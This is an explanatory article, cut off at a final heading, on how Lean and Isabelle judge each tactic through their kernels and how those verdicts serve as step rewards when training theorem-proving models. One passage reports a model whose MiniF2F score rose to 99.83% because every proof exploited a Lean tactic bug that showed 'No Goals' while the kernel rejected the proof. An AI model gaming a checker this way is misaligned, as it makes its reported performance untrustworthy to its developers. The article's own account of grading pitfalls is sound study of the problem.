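# Proof assistants as step checkers: how Lean and Isabelle judge each tactic, and how that verdict is used in training

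## Formal proofs, tactics and step-by-step rewards: the background

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs in a formal language, whether the writer is a person or an AI. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. Mathematicians use them to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to prove that a chip or an operating system meets its specification. Proof assistants check a proof one command at a time, and AI researchers can use the result of each check to guide a model's search for a proof or as a reward in its training.

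In *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who began work on Isabelle in the mid-1980s, traces the design to Edinburgh LCF, which appeared in 1975. Its users started from the theorem they wanted to prove and worked backwards, using commands called tactics. Only one small part of the program, the kernel, could produce a theorem. Both ideas survive in today's systems, and mathematicians have come to trust the results. The 1977 proof of the four colour theorem relied on ad hoc computer code that many people questioned. According to Paulson, the doubts ended in 2005, when Georges Gonthier formalized the theorem in Coq. This trust applies to finished proofs, but an AI in training produces many that are unfinished or broken.

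### Statements, proofs and tactics

A formal statement and its proof are separate objects. Take a small theorem from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial: if p is true and q is true, then "p and q and p" is true. In Lean the statement looks like this:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p
```

The brackets introduce two propositions, p and q, and two hypotheses, named hp and hq, that p and q hold. The formula after the last colon is the conclusion. So far this is only a claim, and an author could write down a false one just as easily. The proof is a further object, the proof term, which encodes the whole argument. For this theorem the current edition of Lean's *Tactics* prints it as

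```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

This is a function that takes the two propositions and the two hypotheses and returns a pair whose second half is also a pair. The nesting matches the two "and" signs in the conclusion. *Pantograph* (2024), which presents a tool that connects AI systems to Lean, explains that the proof assistant checks a proof by working out the term's type (roughly, what the term proves) and comparing it with the statement.

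Such terms are hard to write by hand, though a computer can check them easily, so most people use tactics and let Lean build the term. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with zero or more simpler goals. The goal state is the list of statements still to be proved, each with its available hypotheses. The proof below uses three tactics. The comments, which begin with two dashes, show the goal state at the start and after each line. The sign ⊢ separates the hypotheses from the statement to be proved.

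```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  -- hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p ∧ q ∧ p
  apply And.intro
  -- hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p
  -- hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q ∧ p
  exact hp
  -- hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q ∧ p
  exact And.intro hq hp
  -- no goals
```

`And.intro` is the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B together make a proof of "A and B". The first line applies it backwards, splitting the goal of proving the conjunction into two goals, one for each half. The second line closes the first half with the hypothesis hp. The third line proves the remaining conjunction from hq and hp in one step, leaving no goals. If the second line had been `exact hq`, Lean would have rejected it, because hq is a proof of q and the goal at that point is p.

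The Isabelle proof is nearly the same. It is a shortened version of an example in *The Rules of the Game* (2007), a chapter of the tutorial *Isabelle/HOL* by Nipkow, Paulson and Wenzel. The fat brackets hold the assumptions, the long arrow separates them from the conclusion, and `conjI` is Isabelle's name for Lean's `And.intro` rule.

```
lemma conj_rule: "⟦P; Q⟧ ⟹ P ∧ (Q ∧ P)"
  apply (rule conjI)
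  (* 1. ⟦P; Q⟧ ⟹ P
     2. ⟦P; Q⟧ ⟹ Q ∧ P *)
  apply assumption
  (* 1. ⟦P; Q⟧ ⟹ Q ∧ P *)
  by (rule conjI)
  (* no subgoals *)
```

The `assumption` method looks for a hypothesis that matches the goal. The `by` command runs the method it is given, here another split, and then tries to finish every remaining subgoal by assumption. (This command-by-command style is the older of two. Isabelle now lists the tutorial among its old manuals, and newer material teaches Isar, a structured language that reads more like a written proof.)

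That last Isabelle line replaces three lines in the tutorial's version. Lean's chapter likewise gives a five-line and a two-line proof of the theorem, and both produce the same proof term. So whoever writes the proof decides how large each step is. Both systems also have automation that searches for long stretches of argument by itself, so a single command may stand for a page of reasoning or for something trivial. As a result, a training scheme that rewards each step can give the same mathematics five rewards or two, depending on how the proof is written.

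According to the *Tactic Proofs* section of Lean's reference manual, a tactic fails if it can make no progress and otherwise succeeds with a list of subgoals, which may be empty. If there are subgoals, the original goal is proved once all of them are, so an accepted step in the middle of a proof does not yet establish the goal.

The kernel supplies a second verdict. A tactic is itself a program and may contain bugs, so Lean's tactics only assemble a proof term, which is then passed to the kernel. The kernel, according to the Lean manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". A bug in a tactic should cause nothing worse than a confusing error message. In Isabelle, too, only a small kernel can make theorems, though the mechanism is different. A model writing a proof in Lean can therefore get a response to each tactic as it runs and a final verdict on the whole proof, and AI developers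 have to choose which of these to use in training.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model writes several answers to a problem, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives every token in an answer the same weight, which is the answer's score minus the average score of all the answers in the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model attempts a theorem eight times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in the two successful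 proofs then gets a weight of +1.73, and every token in the six failed ones gets −0.58.

A score like this, given once for a whole answer, is an outcome reward. For a school algebra problem, it usually records whether the final number matches the known solution. For a formal proof, it records whether the proof assistant accepts the complete text. A process reward is a signal for each step. If the three-line Lean proof above contained `exact hq` by mistake, the outcome reward would be 0, while a process reward could mark line one as good and line two as bad. The developer would still have to decide how to treat line three. However, a reward given at every step doesn't always measure the quality of that step. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, receives −1 for each tactic it applies, whether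 or not the tactic is useful. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that this penalty encourages short proofs.

Most mathematics is in ordinary language, where no proof assistant can rule on the steps, and there developers often turn to a process reward model. This is a second model that learns to predict whether a step is correct. In its basic form, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call discriminative, it reads the problem *x* and the solution up to step *t*, and returns a score

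$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the trained network and σ squeezes its output into the range between 0 and 1. Training compares the score with a label for the step. If the label is "correct", a typical penalty is $-\log r_t$, which is small when the score is near 1; if it is "incorrect", the penalty is $-\log(1 - r_t)$. Other process reward models write out a critique first and then give a verdict. The labels may come from people, as in the dataset PRM800K, or from automatic procedures. Developers use the finished model to pick the best of several answers, to guide a search while the answer is still under construction, or to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

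Unlike a proof assistant, a process reward model only estimates whether a step is correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which "correct" labels outnumber "incorrect" ones, because even a wrong solution tends to contain many correct steps before its first decisive error. This problem alone would be a reason to want an exact checker that needs no annotators.

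The main argument for step-level signals is that a single pass or fail on a long proof does not show where the proof went wrong. If a forty-line proof breaks at line 31, the scheme above gives the first thirty lines the same −0.58 as the faulty one, and the model becomes less likely to write any of them, good or bad. Over many attempts this can average out, because sound openings also turn up in successful proofs, but only if some attempts succeed. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, however close one attempt came. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) addresses this problem, known as credit assignment, by using Lean's response to each tactic as the finer signal.

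Training does not necessarily need step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that labels each step of a solution, then judges the whole, and is rewarded only on the final judgement. After training on 3,200 solutions without step labels, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. It beat every other trained process reward model in the comparison. The paper's explanation is that checking the steps helps the model judge the whole, so rewarding the final judgement also strengthens the checking. This result concerns informal solutions, and experiments would have to test whether verdicts on single tactics make better provers.

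Two benchmarks recur in those experiments. MiniF2F is a collection of formal statements drawn mainly from high-school mathematics competitions. ProofNet takes its problems from undergraduate textbooks and is harder for the same models. In Kim and Yun's comparison, the 7-billion-parameter models that write whole proofs solved 46 to 59% of the MiniF2F test problems and 14 to 19% of ProofNet's, with up to 64 attempts per problem.

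### What "correct" might mean

The term "process rewards" covers both human labels and verdicts from a proof assistant, but the two can disagree, because the formal version of a step can fail when the mathematics is fine. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) comes close to using the verdicts as a cheaper and more reliable substitute for human labels. A model writes each step of a proof both as a sentence and in Lean, and Lean's verdict on the formal version becomes the sentence's label. The method also needed a second model to sort out the cases in which the formal version fails but the mathematics is fine.

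Lean can reject a tactic even when the mathematical idea behind it is correct. For example, if h is the hypothesis a = b, the tactic `rw [h]` replaces a with b in the goal. If the goal contains b but no a, the tactic fails, and the user has to write `rw [← h]` to replace b with a. In a written proof, "substitute, using a = b" is correct in either direction.

Lean can also accept a bad step, one that a person grading the proof might well call a blunder. Lean's tutorial includes a proof attempt that starts from the goal 2 + 3 = 5 and applies `generalize 3 = x`, which replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number x. Lean accepts the step, which is sound in the sense that a proof of the new goal would give a proof of the old one. But the new goal is to show that 2 + x = 5 with nothing known about x, which is impossible.

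Human labels depend on the instructions annotators receive. Asking whether a line is helpful might produce different labels from asking whether it follows from the line before. When a line is true but unjustified, ProcessBench counts the gap as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that their Lean-based labels can differ from ProcessBench's on such steps.

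What does a proof assistant establish when it accepts a step, and does a person who marks that step "correct" mean the same thing?

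## How Lean and Isabelle decide whether a tactic is correct

Lean and Isabelle both use a small kernel to check the logic, but at different times, a difference that goes back to a shortage of memory in the early 1970s. Isabelle's kernel carries out every change to the goal state, so each intermediate state has already passed through it. Lean's kernel receives only the finished proof term, and until then code outside the kernel responds to each tactic.

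### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored its proofs in full. The proofs filled the memory of the shared computer it ran on, which could address little more than one megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the results. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes Mike Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer rubbing out earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones on a small blackboard.

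If the system forgets its proofs, something else has to guarantee that every theorem had one. Milner used a feature of programming languages, the abstract data type, which is a type whose values only a fixed set of functions can create. A much reduced version for theorems might offer two functions:

```
assume : formula -> thm      (* from a formula A, make the theorem "A, assuming A" *)
mp     : thm -> thm -> thm   (* from the theorems A ⟹ B and A, make the theorem B *)
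```

The compiler rejects any other code that tries to create a value of type `thm`. A programmer can write a procedure that calls `mp` any number of times and in any order, but if the procedure returns a `thm`, some chain of these calls produced it. If two theorems don't fit together, `mp` raises an error instead of returning a theorem. This design is called the LCF architecture, and the code that defines `thm` is called the kernel.

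Tactics were harder to fit in, because they work backwards from goals, while inference rules work forwards from theorems. In Edinburgh LCF a tactic therefore returned a list of subgoals and a function that would later turn proofs of the subgoals into a proof of the goal. For the goal "A and B", a correct tactic returned the subgoals A and B, with a function that takes the theorems A and B and applies the rule for "and". If a faulty tactic returned only A, the user could prove A without any warning, and only then would the function fail. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, calls such tactics invalid. They can't create a false theorem, but they waste the user's time.

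Isabelle removed the problem by making the unfinished proof a theorem too.

### Isabelle: the goal state is a theorem

Isabelle's *Tactical reasoning*, a chapter of the system's documentation, gives the general form. A goal state with n subgoals is the theorem

$$A_1 \Longrightarrow \dots \Longrightarrow A_n \Longrightarrow \#C$$

This theorem states that the subgoals A₁ to Aₙ together imply C, the statement the user wants to prove. At the start the only subgoal is C, so the first state is C ⟹ #C, which the kernel can produce even when C is false. Each tactic turns the current theorem into another with the same conclusion. When no subgoals remain, the theorem is #C, and a final rule removes the # mark to give C.

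The # has no mathematical content and only marks where the subgoals end. If the statement to be proved is itself an implication, P ⟹ Q, then without the # the finished theorem would look exactly like an unfinished proof of Q with the subgoal P left over.

An Isabelle tactic is a function that takes a theorem representing the current proof state and returns a sequence of theorems representing the possible next states. There may be several next states because a rule can match a goal in more than one way. The sequence is lazy, so Isabelle computes the second state only when a later step needs it, for instance when a search from the first state has failed. An empty sequence means that the tactic has failed. A larger command may then try a different tactic, and if nothing works, the user gets an error message. A non-empty sequence doesn't necessarily mean progress, since the tactic `all_tac` always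 succeeds and returns the state unchanged.

A small theorem shows how this works. If f x = x for every x, then f (f a) = a. On paper the proof is one line, f (f a) = f a = a, which uses the hypothesis twice and joins the two equations by transitivity. In Isabelle it could look like this:

```
lemma
  assumes h: "⋀x. f x = x"
  shows "f (f a) = a"
  apply (rule trans)
  apply (rule h)
  apply (rule h)
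  done
```

The rule `trans` says that r = s and s = t imply r = t. The conclusion fixes r and t but not the middle term s, so Isabelle puts in a placeholder, `?s`, known as a schematic variable. After each command Isabelle holds a different theorem, always under the assumption h:

| Point in the proof | Theorem |
|---|---|
| Start | f (f a) = a ⟹ #(f (f a) = a) |
| After `rule trans` | f (f a) = ?s ⟹ ?s = a ⟹ #(f (f a) = a) |
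| After the first `rule h` | f a = a ⟹ #(f (f a) = a) |
| After the second `rule h` | #(f (f a) = a) |
| After `done` | f (f a) = a |

In the third row, the command addresses only the first subgoal, but the second changes too. To use h on the first subgoal, Isabelle has to match f ?x = ?x with f (f a) = ?s. The left-hand sides match only if ?x is f a, and the right-hand sides then make ?s equal to f a as well. Both subgoals belong to one theorem, so the kernel substitutes f a for ?s everywhere in it, which changes the second subgoal from ?s = a to f a = a.

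A tactic can make a subgoal unprovable by filling a placeholder with a value that works only for another subgoal. According to the documentation, `eq_assume_tac` cannot do this, because it fills in no placeholders and closes a subgoal only if the subgoal already equals one of its assumptions. The usual assumption tactic does fill in placeholders, so it lacks this guarantee.

The kernel guarantees that every state is a theorem, but not that every tactic follows the documented rules. For example, a tactic should leave the main conclusion alone and signal ordinary failure by returning an empty sequence. Higher-level code enforces some of these rules. Breaking the others makes a tactic awkward to use or to combine with other tactics, but doesn't admit a false theorem. As one deliberate exception, Isabelle lets trusted external programs, known as oracles, create theorems without going through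 the inference rules. According to Paulson's 2012 slides, normal proofs never use oracles, and Isabelle keeps track of every theorem that depends on one.

### Lean: the tactic fills a hole and the kernel checks the term

Lean's goal state is a list of holes in an unfinished proof term. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that Lean handles one declaration at a time, first parsing it and then elaborating it, which means translating the user's text into a much simpler core language. When the elaborator reaches `by`, it starts the tactic interpreter to construct the missing term (*Running Tactics*, in the same reference). The kernel then checks the result.

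Each hole is a metavariable, written with a question mark. It has a list of available hypotheses and a target, the statement that the missing term must prove. A tactic closes a goal by assigning a term to its metavariable. Any new metavariables in that term become the next goals.

*MetaM*, a chapter of the Lean community's guide for tactic writers, works through a theorem about f (f a), with comments that show the goals after each line.

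```
theorem twice (α : Type) (f : α → α) (a : α)
    (h : ∀ x, f x = x) : f (f a) = a := by
  apply Eq.trans
  -- ?m2 : f (f a) = ?b
  -- ?m3 : ?b = a
  -- ?b  : α
  apply h
  -- ?m3 : f a = a
  apply h
  -- no goals
```

The proof starts with a single hole, ?m1, for a proof of f (f a) = a. The first `apply` fills it with an application of transitivity, `Eq.trans`, which contains three new holes. Two are for proofs of the equations f (f a) = ?b and ?b = a. The third is the middle term ?b itself, which must be an element of α, the type of a. Lean lists ?b as a goal like the others, although it stands for an object rather than a proof.

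The second `apply` assigns ?m2 := h (f a). This is a proof of f (f a) = f a, so ?b must be f a, and the tactic records that assignment too. The list of goals shrinks from three to one. A program that rewarded each step for the number of goals it closes would give this step two points, and the identical command on the next line only one. That last command assigns ?m3 := h a, and the end of the `by` block is the cue for Lean to replace every metavariable with its value:

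```
Eq.trans (b := f a) (h (f a)) (h a)
```

The kernel can start checking only now that the term is complete. The term h (f a) proves f (f a) = f a, the term h a proves f a = a, and transitivity combines these into f (f a) = a. The kernel compares this result with the theorem's statement. According to ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the two must be "definitionally equal", which means that they compute to the same thing, as 2 and 1 + 1 do. The completed term already contains the middle term, shown as `b := f a`, so the kernel does not have to find it. The elaborator does that kind of matching (unification), which helps keep the kernel small.

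The check can in principle run forever. According to the Lean reference, the only known cases involve code written to cause this. But a very slow check can't be distinguished from an endless one while it is running, so a training system with a time limit needs a rule for proofs that Lean has neither accepted nor rejected when time runs out.

### Why a term can fail after every tactic has succeeded

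Most bad steps in Lean fail at once. For instance, the elaborator rejects `exact hq` in the background section by comparing what `hq` proves with the goal, without involving the kernel. But this check happens only if the tactic's code performs it, because the basic operation that assigns a term to a metavariable doesn't test whether the term fits. According to the Lean community's guide, tactic authors must make sure of that themselves.

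In *Naive question*, posted on the Lean community's chat forum, Gadgil (2021) asked what would happen if a tactic only reported that no goals were left. Mario Carneiro, whose master's thesis describes Lean's logic, replied that the compiler wouldn't catch it. The user would see an empty list of goals and appear to have finished, but would then get a lower-level error about an incomplete term. Carneiro added that a correct tactic must either return the goal it was given or assign that goal a term that will be complete once all the returned goals have complete terms. An older Lean manual warned of the same late failure. Such a tactic is in effect an invalid tactic in the Edinburgh LCF sense, since the kernel rejects the false theorem, but only after the user has done the work.

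This can mislead an AI in training. Gittis (2025), in *Potential tactic bug*, reported that a model's score on MiniF2F had risen to 99.83%. All the proofs exploited one bug involving a shared middle term like ?b above. In the posted example, the model reduced the problem to proving 2 < 2, then used transitivity to split this goal into 2 < ?b and ?b ≤ 2. One tactic closed the first goal with a proof for a number larger than 2, but did not record that number as the value of ?b. The next tactic closed the second goal by taking ?b to be 0. Each half was fine by itself, and Lean displayed "No Goals" at the end of the proof. The kernel, which had to check both halves as one term, rejected the proof. Its error message appeared at the theorem's name, but Gittis had always looked for errors at the last tactic.

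The same trick would not work in Isabelle. There the state would be the theorem 2 < ?b ⟹ ?b ≤ 2 ⟹ #(2 < 2). Proving the first subgoal with 3 for ?b makes the kernel substitute 3 throughout, which leaves 3 ≤ 2 ⟹ #(2 < 2). The remaining subgoal, 3 ≤ 2, is false and so can't be proved.

A Lean proof can also reach the kernel with a part still missing. monbru (2025), in *found a "(kernel) declaration has metavariables"*, posted a short proof that had no goals left but that the kernel rejected as incomplete. The problem apparently came from an argument that a tactic normally fills in automatically. Some interfaces between Lean and AI systems call the kernel after each tactic to catch such cases earlier.

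Lean may move on to other work before the kernel has finished checking a proof. Since v4.17.0, Lean has run kernel checking in parallel with elaboration, and the notes for a later release describe elaborating the proofs of different theorems in parallel as well. A program that reads Lean's output therefore has to wait for all the messages about a theorem before counting it as proved.

### Errors inside a Lean tactic block

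A failed tactic in Lean behaves much like an exception in a programming language. According to the Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language*, the failure propagates outward until another command handles it. A plain list of tactics usually has no handler, so the block ends at the failed line and Lean does not check the lines below it.

Several commands handle failures, so an accepted line may contain tactics that failed. `first | t₁ | t₂` tries t₁, then t₂ if t₁ fails. `try t` succeeds even when t fails, and `any_goals t` succeeds if t works on at least one goal.

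Lean also has error recovery, which lets a user see more than the first mistake in a long proof. Some tactics respond to a failure by logging the error and closing the goal with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of anything. The script then continues. Take the proof of "p and q and p" from the background section, with the mistaken `exact hq` in its second line. The version below starts after the theorem's statement, which is unchanged. It uses `case`, which selects a goal by name and recovers from errors by logging them and moving on.

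```
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact hq                  -- error: hq does not prove p
  case right => exact And.intro hq hp    -- runs without error
```

Lean reports the mistake and still checks the last line, which is correct, but the theorem as a whole fails. The layout of a proof can therefore affect whether a step after an error gets its own verdict, even when the mathematics is the same.

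Lean has to turn error recovery off in some places, such as when it tries the alternatives in `first | t₁ | t₂`. If t₁ could log an error and close its goal with `sorry`, Lean would never treat it as a failure or try t₂. Lean's programming documentation describes a setting, `recover`, that controls this behaviour, and a command that turns it off while such alternatives run.

Nested proofs add another layer. The tactic `have` introduces an intermediate result, and the proof of that result can be a `by` block inside the main one. van Doorn (2024), in *have tactic error recovery*, gave this example:

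```
example : True := by
  have h : True := by
    exact False.elim    -- error
  assumption            -- no error
```

The inner proof is wrong, and Lean reports the error there. Lean then adds h to the hypotheses as if the inner proof had worked, and the outer script continues and uses h. Floris van Doorn compared this with a version that gives the faulty term directly, as `have h : True := False.elim`. In that version, Lean also reported an error on the unchanged last line, that there were no goals to solve. Kyle Miller attributed this to a Lean routine that ignored the setting for replacing a faulty term with `sorry`, and proposed a fix.

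A developer who uses Lean's error messages to label steps has to account for the fact that a line without an error may never have run, and that an error may be only a side effect of an earlier one.

### When Isabelle reports a proof that it checks in parallel

Isabelle's kernel takes part in every step, but when the system checks proofs in parallel, it can move on to later theorems before reporting that an earlier proof has failed. Checking large collections of proofs takes a lot of computing time, and Wenzel's *Parallel Proof Checking in Isabelle/Isar* describes how to spread the work over several processors. A later theorem needs only the statement of an earlier one, so Isabelle can treat the earlier theorem as available while a separate task is still checking its proof. An older Isabelle manual lists three settings: no parallel proofs, parallel checking of whole proofs, and parallel checking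 of nested proofs as well.

In batch mode, which processes a whole project without interaction, Isabelle starts the proofs as separate tasks and waits for all of them at the end. *Parallel and Asynchronous Proof-checking* (2013) explains that this is enough because no proof depends on the steps inside another, so it only matters that they all finish. In an interactive session, however, some commands must check immediately whether a proof inside them has succeeded.

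Isabelle's editor may continue past a failed proof. Joachim Breitner tried a 2013 test release on a file whose first lemma was "True", with the proof `by (rule conjI)`. The proof fails because that rule proves conjunctions, but Breitner reported that the file as a whole "works fine". Makarius Wenzel suggested turning off parallel proofs, which would mostly restore the previous release's error behaviour but make checking slower. The editor marks the failed step, but at the end of the proof it can still print the lemma as a theorem, even if the lemma is false, such as n = n + 1.

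A more serious example comes from a 2016 thread on the Isabelle developers' mailing list, *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, in which a user posted a theory that the editor accepted but the batch build rejected. The proof produced a different theorem from the one Isabelle had assumed it would. The editor showed no error even when a second theory imported the first. The reply was that this was expected, because the editor never "closes" the checking process, while batch mode collects all the separate tasks and compares the results. Grading proofs reliably with Isabelle therefore requires a batch build.

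### Whether to keep the proof

Milner threw proofs away because memory was scarce. Paulson, who wrote the 2022 article on a machine with 32 gigabytes, still thinks Milner was right. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson notes that Lean's own logic treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Once a proof is known to exist, Lean has no logical use for its details, yet it keeps terms that can take up tens of megabytes. An LCF kernel checks each inference as it happens and the abstract type prevents cheating, so Paulson argues that a stored term serves no further purpose. This is compatible with Andrej Bauer's view in *What is a formal proof?* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016) that a formal proof is a complete derivation meant to convince a machine, and through it people, and that a system can communicate and verify one without storing it explicitly.

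Paulson's 2022 article also states the main objection to LCF systems. They issue no certificate that someone else could check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel. The alternative is to meet the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to produce full proofs that a small independent program can check. A sceptic can then write that program and trust only the logic of the original system. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968.

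Lean's developers defend stored proofs on both counts. In Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which doesn't mention Paulson, they say that stored proofs use fewer resources than people often assume. The kernel stores repeated parts of a term once, and when a user imports a library, Lean usually doesn't load the proof terms of its theorems. The page gives no measurements, but Lean's release notes report that a change to a single arithmetic tactic, `omega`, cut one compiled library file from 20 megabytes to 5 and shrank the standard library as a whole by about 5%. So proof terms can be very bulky, as Paulson complains, but better engineering can make them much smaller.

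The stronger part of the reply is that anyone can export a Lean proof and check it later, on another machine, with a program by a different author. According to the FAQ, this is more important than ever now that AI systems generate very large proofs. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June list four kernels in three programming languages and a website where people can submit more. If two kernels give different verdicts on a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Stored terms also let developers add features such as parallel tactics without changing the kernel.

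These benefits require someone to run the second check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, points out that for proofs nobody has exported, users are also trusting parts of Lean outside the kernel. In an ordinary training run, Isabelle may even have the practical advantage, because its kernel has produced every intermediate state. Lean is better when the proof comes from someone the reader doesn't trust, because the reader can choose the checker.

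Both kernels ignore the script itself and check only the logical inferences it produces. As a further safeguard, Paulson wants scripts to state their intermediate claims openly, for sceptical mathematicians who may not trust any kernel. A legible proof can even expose a wrong definition, because its steps won't follow the reasoning a mathematician expects.

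## What an accepted step guarantees and what it leaves open

An accepted tactic links the old goal to the new ones. If the tactic replaces a goal G with the goals G₁ to Gₙ, the step is locally sound when proofs of G₁ to Gₙ would together give a proof of G. If n is 0, the step has proved G outright. If the new goals share an unknown, such as the middle term in a transitivity step, their proofs must all use the same value for it.

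Isabelle's kernel checks the link between one proof state and the next before the next state appears, while Lean's kernel checks it only in the finished proof term. Kim and Yun, who work with Lean, treat every tactic that raises no error as locally sound, which is correct as long as the tactic has no bug.

If Lean accepts a step, proofs of the new goals G₁ to Gₙ together give a proof of the old goal G. So if G has no proof, at least one of the new goals has none either. A model that tries to prove a false theorem can therefore never finish, even though Lean may accept every step it takes.

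Lean's users can also be confused about what acceptance means. On the Lean community's forum, Cha (2025) posted an attempt to prove "p or q or r" from the hypothesis r. Its only tactic, `apply Or.inr`, reduces the goal to "q or r". Lean displayed an error, and Cha asked in what sense the tactic had succeeded. Jovan Gerbscheid replied that the tactic itself had raised no error, and that Lean had checked for remaining goals after the last tactic and reported the one it found. A program that labels steps from Lean's error messages has to attribute this error to the whole proof rather than to the tactic.

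### Three meanings of "correct"

Calling a step correct can mean that it is locally sound, that it leads to a completable state (one whose remaining goals can all be proved), or that it makes progress towards a finished proof. Lean and Isabelle test only local soundness. Lean accepts all four steps in the table below.

| Tactic | Goal before | Goal after | Locally sound | Completable afterwards | Progress |
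|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `right` | 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1 | 1 = 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| `left` | 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1 | 0 = 1 | yes | no | no |
| `intros` | 1 = 1 | 1 = 1 | yes | yes | no |
| `symm` | a + b = b + a | b + a = a + b | yes | yes | no |

According to Imperial College London's Lean help page *left*, the `left` tactic applies the theorem that P implies "P or Q". This theorem holds for every P and Q, so the step is sound even when P is "0 = 1". A proof of 0 = 1 would prove "0 = 1 or Q", but no such proof exists.

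Other tactics can lead to a dead end from almost any goal. According to Lean's *Tactic Reference*, `exfalso` replaces the current goal with False. The step is always sound, because anything follows from False, and it is useful in proofs by contradiction. But unless the hypotheses contradict each other, the new goal can't be proved. The `clear` tactic deletes a hypothesis and, according to *The Lean Language Reference*, fails only if something still refers to it. In the earlier proof of "p and q and p", Lean would accept `clear hp` as the first step, although nobody could then prove p.

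A developer who wants to penalize dead ends also has to decide which step to blame. After a bad `left`, every later state is uncompletable too, even those that follow sensible tactics. The step to blame is the one that turned a completable state into an uncompletable one.

### Dead ends through shared unknowns

A step that solves one goal can also make another impossible to prove, if the two share an unknown. *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023), which presents a proof search tactic for Lean, gives the example of finding a natural number ?m with ?m > 0 and ?m < 3. If a tactic closes the first goal with a proof that 5 > 0, the second becomes 5 < 3. The number of open goals has fallen from two to one, but the remaining goal can't be proved.

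Goals that share an unknown are called coupled, and the order in which a prover works on them can matter. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a state with two goals, to supply a natural number ?x and to prove ?x ≥ 2. A prover that starts with the number can put in 0 and get stuck. If it starts with the inequality, it can use the rule that every number is at least as large as itself, which sets ?x to 2 and so solves the other goal too. The paper suggests using the number of goals coupled to a goal and its ancestors as one measure of a proof's difficulty.

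Some tactics, such as Isabelle's `eq_assume_tac`, avoid the danger by not filling in shared unknowns. Isabelle also has a family of matching tactics, such as `match_tac`, that apply a rule only if doing so fills in no unknowns in the goal state. In rare situations, these matching tactics fail even though an acceptable match exists.

Aesop can instead try more than one value for ?m. When a rule sets ?m to 5 while proving ?m > 0, Aesop adds the other goal, now 5 < 3, as an extra subgoal of that rule's application. The application counts as proved only if 5 < 3 is also proved. The original goals stay in the search tree with ?m still unassigned, so Aesop can go back and try 1.

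### Safe and unsafe rules

The search tools in both systems sort rules by whether they can lead to a dead end. According to Isabelle's *theory Generic*, the source of an older manual chapter on automation, a safe rule never turns a provable goal into an unprovable set of subgoals. Splitting "P and Q" into P and Q is safe, because if the conjunction is provable, so are both halves. Reducing "P or Q" to P is unsafe. A rule that applies a hypothesis about every x to one particular value and then discards the general hypothesis is also unsafe, because a later step might need it.

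Classical logic has a safe rule for proving P ∨ Q, in which the prover assumes that Q is false and then proves P. If Q is true, this assumption is contradictory and P follows from it. For 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1, the new goal is to prove 0 = 1 from the assumption 1 ≠ 1, which is easy. The `left` tactic also leaves 0 = 1 to prove, but without the assumption, so that goal is unprovable.

Isabelle's classical reasoner applies safe rules first and unsafe ones only when nothing else works. One of its tools, `blast`, limits the number of unsafe steps in a proof. By default, it sets the limit to zero and raises it in stages to 20.

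Aesop uses this distinction to decide when it can discard a goal. After applying a safe rule, it never returns to the original goal. After applying an unsafe rule, it keeps the original goal in the queue in case it can't prove the new ones. Users give each unsafe rule a rough probability of success, and Limperg and From set the rules for choosing the left or right side of an "or" at 50%. A goal's priority is the product of the probabilities on the path to it, so after two such choices it is 25%. Aesop works next on the goal with the highest priority. If it finds no rule that helps with 0 = 1, it still has the original goal and can choose the right-hand side.

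Aesop doesn't check whether the rules a user labels safe are safe. A wrong label can make the search miss a proof, but the kernel still checks the result, so a false theorem can't pass.

The correct label can also depend on the other rules. Suppose one rule proves "P and Q" as a whole, but no rule proves P or Q separately. Splitting the conjunction is then a mistake, even though both halves are provable in the logic. So "completable" may mean that some proof exists, or that a particular prover could find one, and a label based on a failed search tells us only about the second. The Isabelle chapter calls the safe/unsafe distinction vague and says it may be only a way of giving some rules priority.

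### Empty steps and the trouble with measuring progress

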